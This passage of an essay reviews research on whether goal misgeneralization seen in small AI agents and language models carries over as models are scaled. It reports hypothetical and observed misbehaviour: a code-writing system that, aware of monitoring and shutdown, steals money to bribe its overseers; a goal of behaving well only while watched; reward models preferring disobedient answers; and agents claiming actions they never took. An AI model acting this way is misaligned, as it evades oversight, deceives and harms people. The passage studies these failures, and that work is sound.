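Shah and colleagues left the effect of scale to future work. Many of their examples were "deliberately designed" to show a model learning an unintended goal, so they are little help in estimating how often this happens. In one example, they prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, with ten worked examples of evaluating an expression with two unknown variables. In each, the model first asked for the variables' values. When a new expression had no unknowns, Gopher often asked a redundant question anyway, such as "What's 6?" A very large model can evidently pick up an unintended goal from ambiguous examples, but Shah and colleagues did not compare Gopher with smaller models.

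*STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent trained to follow instructions in the video game Minecraft. When prompted with a video of someone punching a cow, the agent sometimes ran to the nearest animal of any kind and punched that. Lifshitz and colleagues informally observed that such mistakes became less common with scale. However, their example concerns the amount of training data, and all their scaling experiments used a model with 248 million parameters. Asked to look up and punch a tree, an agent trained on less data often looked up and punched the air, while one trained on more data first walked over to a tree. Punching the air also looks more like a lack of skill than the competent pursuit of another goal. The observation is therefore weak evidence about model size, and Lifshitz and colleagues called for closer measurement.

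In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) varied model size. They fine-tuned reward models to judge which of two responses better follows an instruction, then tested them on data unlike the fine-tuning data. Most of the 69 tests involved a big change of subject or format. For instance, after fine-tuning on Python programming, a model with 30 billion parameters judged 84% of US history questions correctly. The others were probing tests, built to reveal particular failures. In one, the instruction offers the responder $100 to disobey it, and the fine-tuned model often preferred the disobedient answer.

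Larger models did better when the change was merely big, but on average they did no better on the probing tests. The probing tests are much closer to separating inputs, so this result gives a reason not to expect size alone to fix a bad preference. However, reward models don't act, and a preference for disobedient answers is not yet a goal that a model pursues.

The larger models' mistakes also had more in common with the mistakes of the same models before fine-tuning. As a baseline, Clymer and colleagues selected whichever response was more predictable to each pretrained model. They measured overlap as the share of examples that both the baseline and the fine-tuned model got wrong, out of those that either got wrong. If the baseline missed 40 examples and the fine-tuned model missed 30, including 20 that the baseline also missed, the overlap would be 20 out of 50, or 40%. The increase in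 overlap with model size probably isn't a side effect of changing accuracy, because two models that make fewer mistakes should share a smaller proportion of them by chance.

At 30 billion parameters, the fine-tuned model agreed with the baseline on 70% of test examples and with the correct answer on only 66%. Pretraining seems to have strongly influenced these models' preferences after fine-tuning, perhaps more so in larger models. Clymer and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to rely on predictability, but found only weak support for this.

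Their results also give some support to forecasting from small models. Across the 69 tests, accuracy at 30 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy at 3 billion, 0.90 at 7 billion and 0.95 at 13 billion. Squaring these figures shows that a linear forecast would capture about 55%, 81% and 90% of the variation. The smallest model came from a different family, so its lower figure may not be due to size alone. The correlations also combine both kinds of test. Models tended to do well on one kind and badly on the other, so the correlation among the probing tests alone could be lower. Clymer and colleagues caution that all the models were within a factor of ten in size.

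More recent work raises the possibility that large models' failures fit any single goal less well. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

On a multiple-choice question, bias is a tendency to pick one particular wrong answer, and variance is a tendency to pick inconsistently. Consistent pursuit of a wrong goal would show up as bias. In a synthetic environment, variance became the larger part of the error as models grew. But a wrong goal can persist even as variance's share of the error rises. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 0.06 and a variance of 0.04, and a large one has 0.01 and 0.03. Variance's share rises from 40% to 75%, but the large model still makes some consistent errors, and those might be the dangerous ones.

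Habits can fade with size too. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies small language-model agents that repeat a call to a software tool after seeing the same call fail. The effect shrank steadily with size in every model family tested, up to 1.7 billion parameters, and the paper does not extrapolate further. Repeating a failed call is a habit, and nothing suggests that the agents wanted to fail. Lack of skill can also make an agent's goals hard to infer. In 18% of their actions, the same agents wrote prose where a call was needed, for instance announcing that they had cancelled a meeting without cancelling it.

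None of these studies trained agents of several widths on the same ambiguous data and counted how often they learned each of two goals. We would need that measurement to forecast whether learned goals stay the same as models grow.

### Agents that make their own training data

Yang and Hu's theorem does not cover agents that collect their own training data, and small early differences between such agents can grow. In a simple model, an agent can earn the same reward from either of two objects. It gets better at reaching whichever one it practises with, and so chooses that one more often. Let p be its probability of choosing the first object, and d = log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose d starts at about 1/√n in a network of width n, with a random sign, and each round of experience multiplies it by 1.1. At width 10,000, one agent might start with d = 0.01 and another with d = −0.01, so they choose the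 first object 50.25% and 49.75% of the time. After 50 rounds, each d has been multiplied by about 117, and the agents choose the first object 76% and 24% of the time.

This model still has an infinite-width limit. After any fixed number of rounds, d approaches zero as the width n grows. But keeping d below 0.1 requires a width of about 1.4 million after 50 rounds and about 19 billion after 100. The limit could therefore be useless for predicting the goals of real agents, even though Yang and Hu may well be right that their method extends to reinforcement learning.

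Feedback can also correct a goal. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more are standing. As the agent got better at chopping, it destroyed nearly all the trees in most copies of its environment and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. Its mistake had produced the data that distinguished "chop as fast as possible" from "chop sustainably". When the team changed the environment so that trees could die out permanently, the agent drove them to extinction and could not recover. Two agents that learned at different speeds could seem to have different goals at a given moment, even if both would eventually chop sustainably.

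In early work on μP-like scaling in reinforcement learning, *CompleteP for RL* (Lee, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared the NTK parameterization with CompleteP, which is designed to preserve feature learning as networks grow. Agents trained with CompleteP learned more efficiently, and settings tuned on small agents worked more reliably on larger ones. Most of the relevant theory assumes a fixed dataset, so it is encouraging that its predictions held up in this setting. The comparison was about learning and tuning, though, and a transferable learning rate is no better evidence of a shared goal in reinforcement learning than in supervised training.

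*Scaling Limits of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) reports less encouraging results. It tested networks of different widths on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. μP prevented training from diverging at every setting tested, but its return was only 49.7, compared with 72.1 for NTK and 79.6 for mean-field scaling, which diverged at large widths. The maximum return is 500, so none of the agents balanced the pole for long. The gap between μP and mean-field scaling may reflect how the learning rates were set, since Everett and colleagues found that the two train almost identically with suitable learning rates.

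Creus Castanyer, Obando Ceron and colleagues (2025) note in *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that scaling up deep reinforcement learning networks often makes performance worse. Their analyses suggest that the cause is constantly changing data combined with badly behaved gradients, which they trace to poor choices of architecture. Someone comparing agents of different sizes could easily mistake this loss of skill for a change of goal.

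Reinforcement learning also adds hyperparameters that μP does not cover. When developers train a language model this way, they often sample several responses to each prompt and reinforce the better ones. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested groups of 4 to 32 responses on models with 7 billion parameters. The best group size increased with the amount of computation, so a size tuned in a run with little computation could be wrong for a run with more.

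### Fine-tuning from different starting points

μP's theory assumes random starting weights, while fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model. In principle this need not matter. Pretraining followed by fine-tuning is one long sequence of examples, and if every width went through the same sequence under μP, the argument for a shared limit could cover both stages.

Larger models usually pretrain on more and different text, so they have learned different functions by the time fine-tuning starts. Warstadt and colleagues found that more pretraining alone can change which rule fine-tuning favours, and Clymer and colleagues' results suggest that what a model learned in pretraining may matter more as models grow. A small and a large model could therefore come to pursue different goals after fine-tuning on the same data.

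*Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) derives scaling rules for fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the pretrained weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The learning rate has to change with the network's width and with the rank of the added matrices, which sets how many independent directions they can adjust. The rules keep the changes to the network's features from exploding or vanishing over a fixed number of steps. They control how much fine-tuning changes the features, but they don't determine whether it strengthens the goal "follow the instruction" or "sound like a helpful person".

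Goals should carry over best when the large model is built from the small one. *μpscaling small models* (2026) widens a trained network, adds random noise to its weights and trains it further. The best learning rate and the best amount of noise generally transferred across widths. With very little noise, the procedure was equivalent to training the small model for longer. The large model would then start with any proxy goal the small one had learned, and further training on ambiguous data would do little to remove it. However, the goal would carry over because the weights were copied, whether or not the best learning rate stayed the same across widths. The best amount of noise was also well above the level at which the widened network simply continues the small one's training, so even with this method the large model may not fully inherit the small one's goals.

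### Goals that a small model cannot have

Some goals require concepts that a small model lacks. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that writes changes to software, which humans accept by clicking a "merge" button. The system learns the proxy goal of getting people to click the button. For a long time the best way to do so is to write useful code, so the system looks well behaved. Once it understands that people monitor it and could shut it down, it finds other methods, such as stealing money to bribe them. The researchers consider the details quite implausible, but say they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

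A small model might learn the same proxy goal but do nothing worse than write mediocre code, because it could not plan a theft. Or it might be unable to represent the goal. For example, a model can learn the goal "behave well while people are watching" only if it has some notion of being watched. Shah and colleagues point out that a system with this kind of goal would behave exactly like an honest one throughout training. If only large models can form such goals, experiments on small models will not reveal them.

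A small model's proxy goal is still informative. The CoinRun agents show, without any assumption about scale, that a correct reward and real skill do not guarantee the intended goal. Researchers can test an agent of any width on levels where the coin has been moved, and can try randomizing the coin's position in a few training levels. Studying the agent that hoarded shields also pointed to a specific fix, since agents trained on episodes of 100 steps met situations without monsters and collected apples as intended.

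Clymer and colleagues compare their tests to wind tunnels, where engineers test aircraft parts before flight. Wind tunnels work well for small models because engineers know which quantities must match those of the full-size plane, such as the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in the air. μP provides a similar matching rule for the size of feature changes, but no one has identified the quantities that would have to match for two agents to learn the same goal. Until someone does, finding a proxy goal in a small agent is a good reason to test a large one for it, but a small agent that passes every test is only weak evidence that the large one will pass too.
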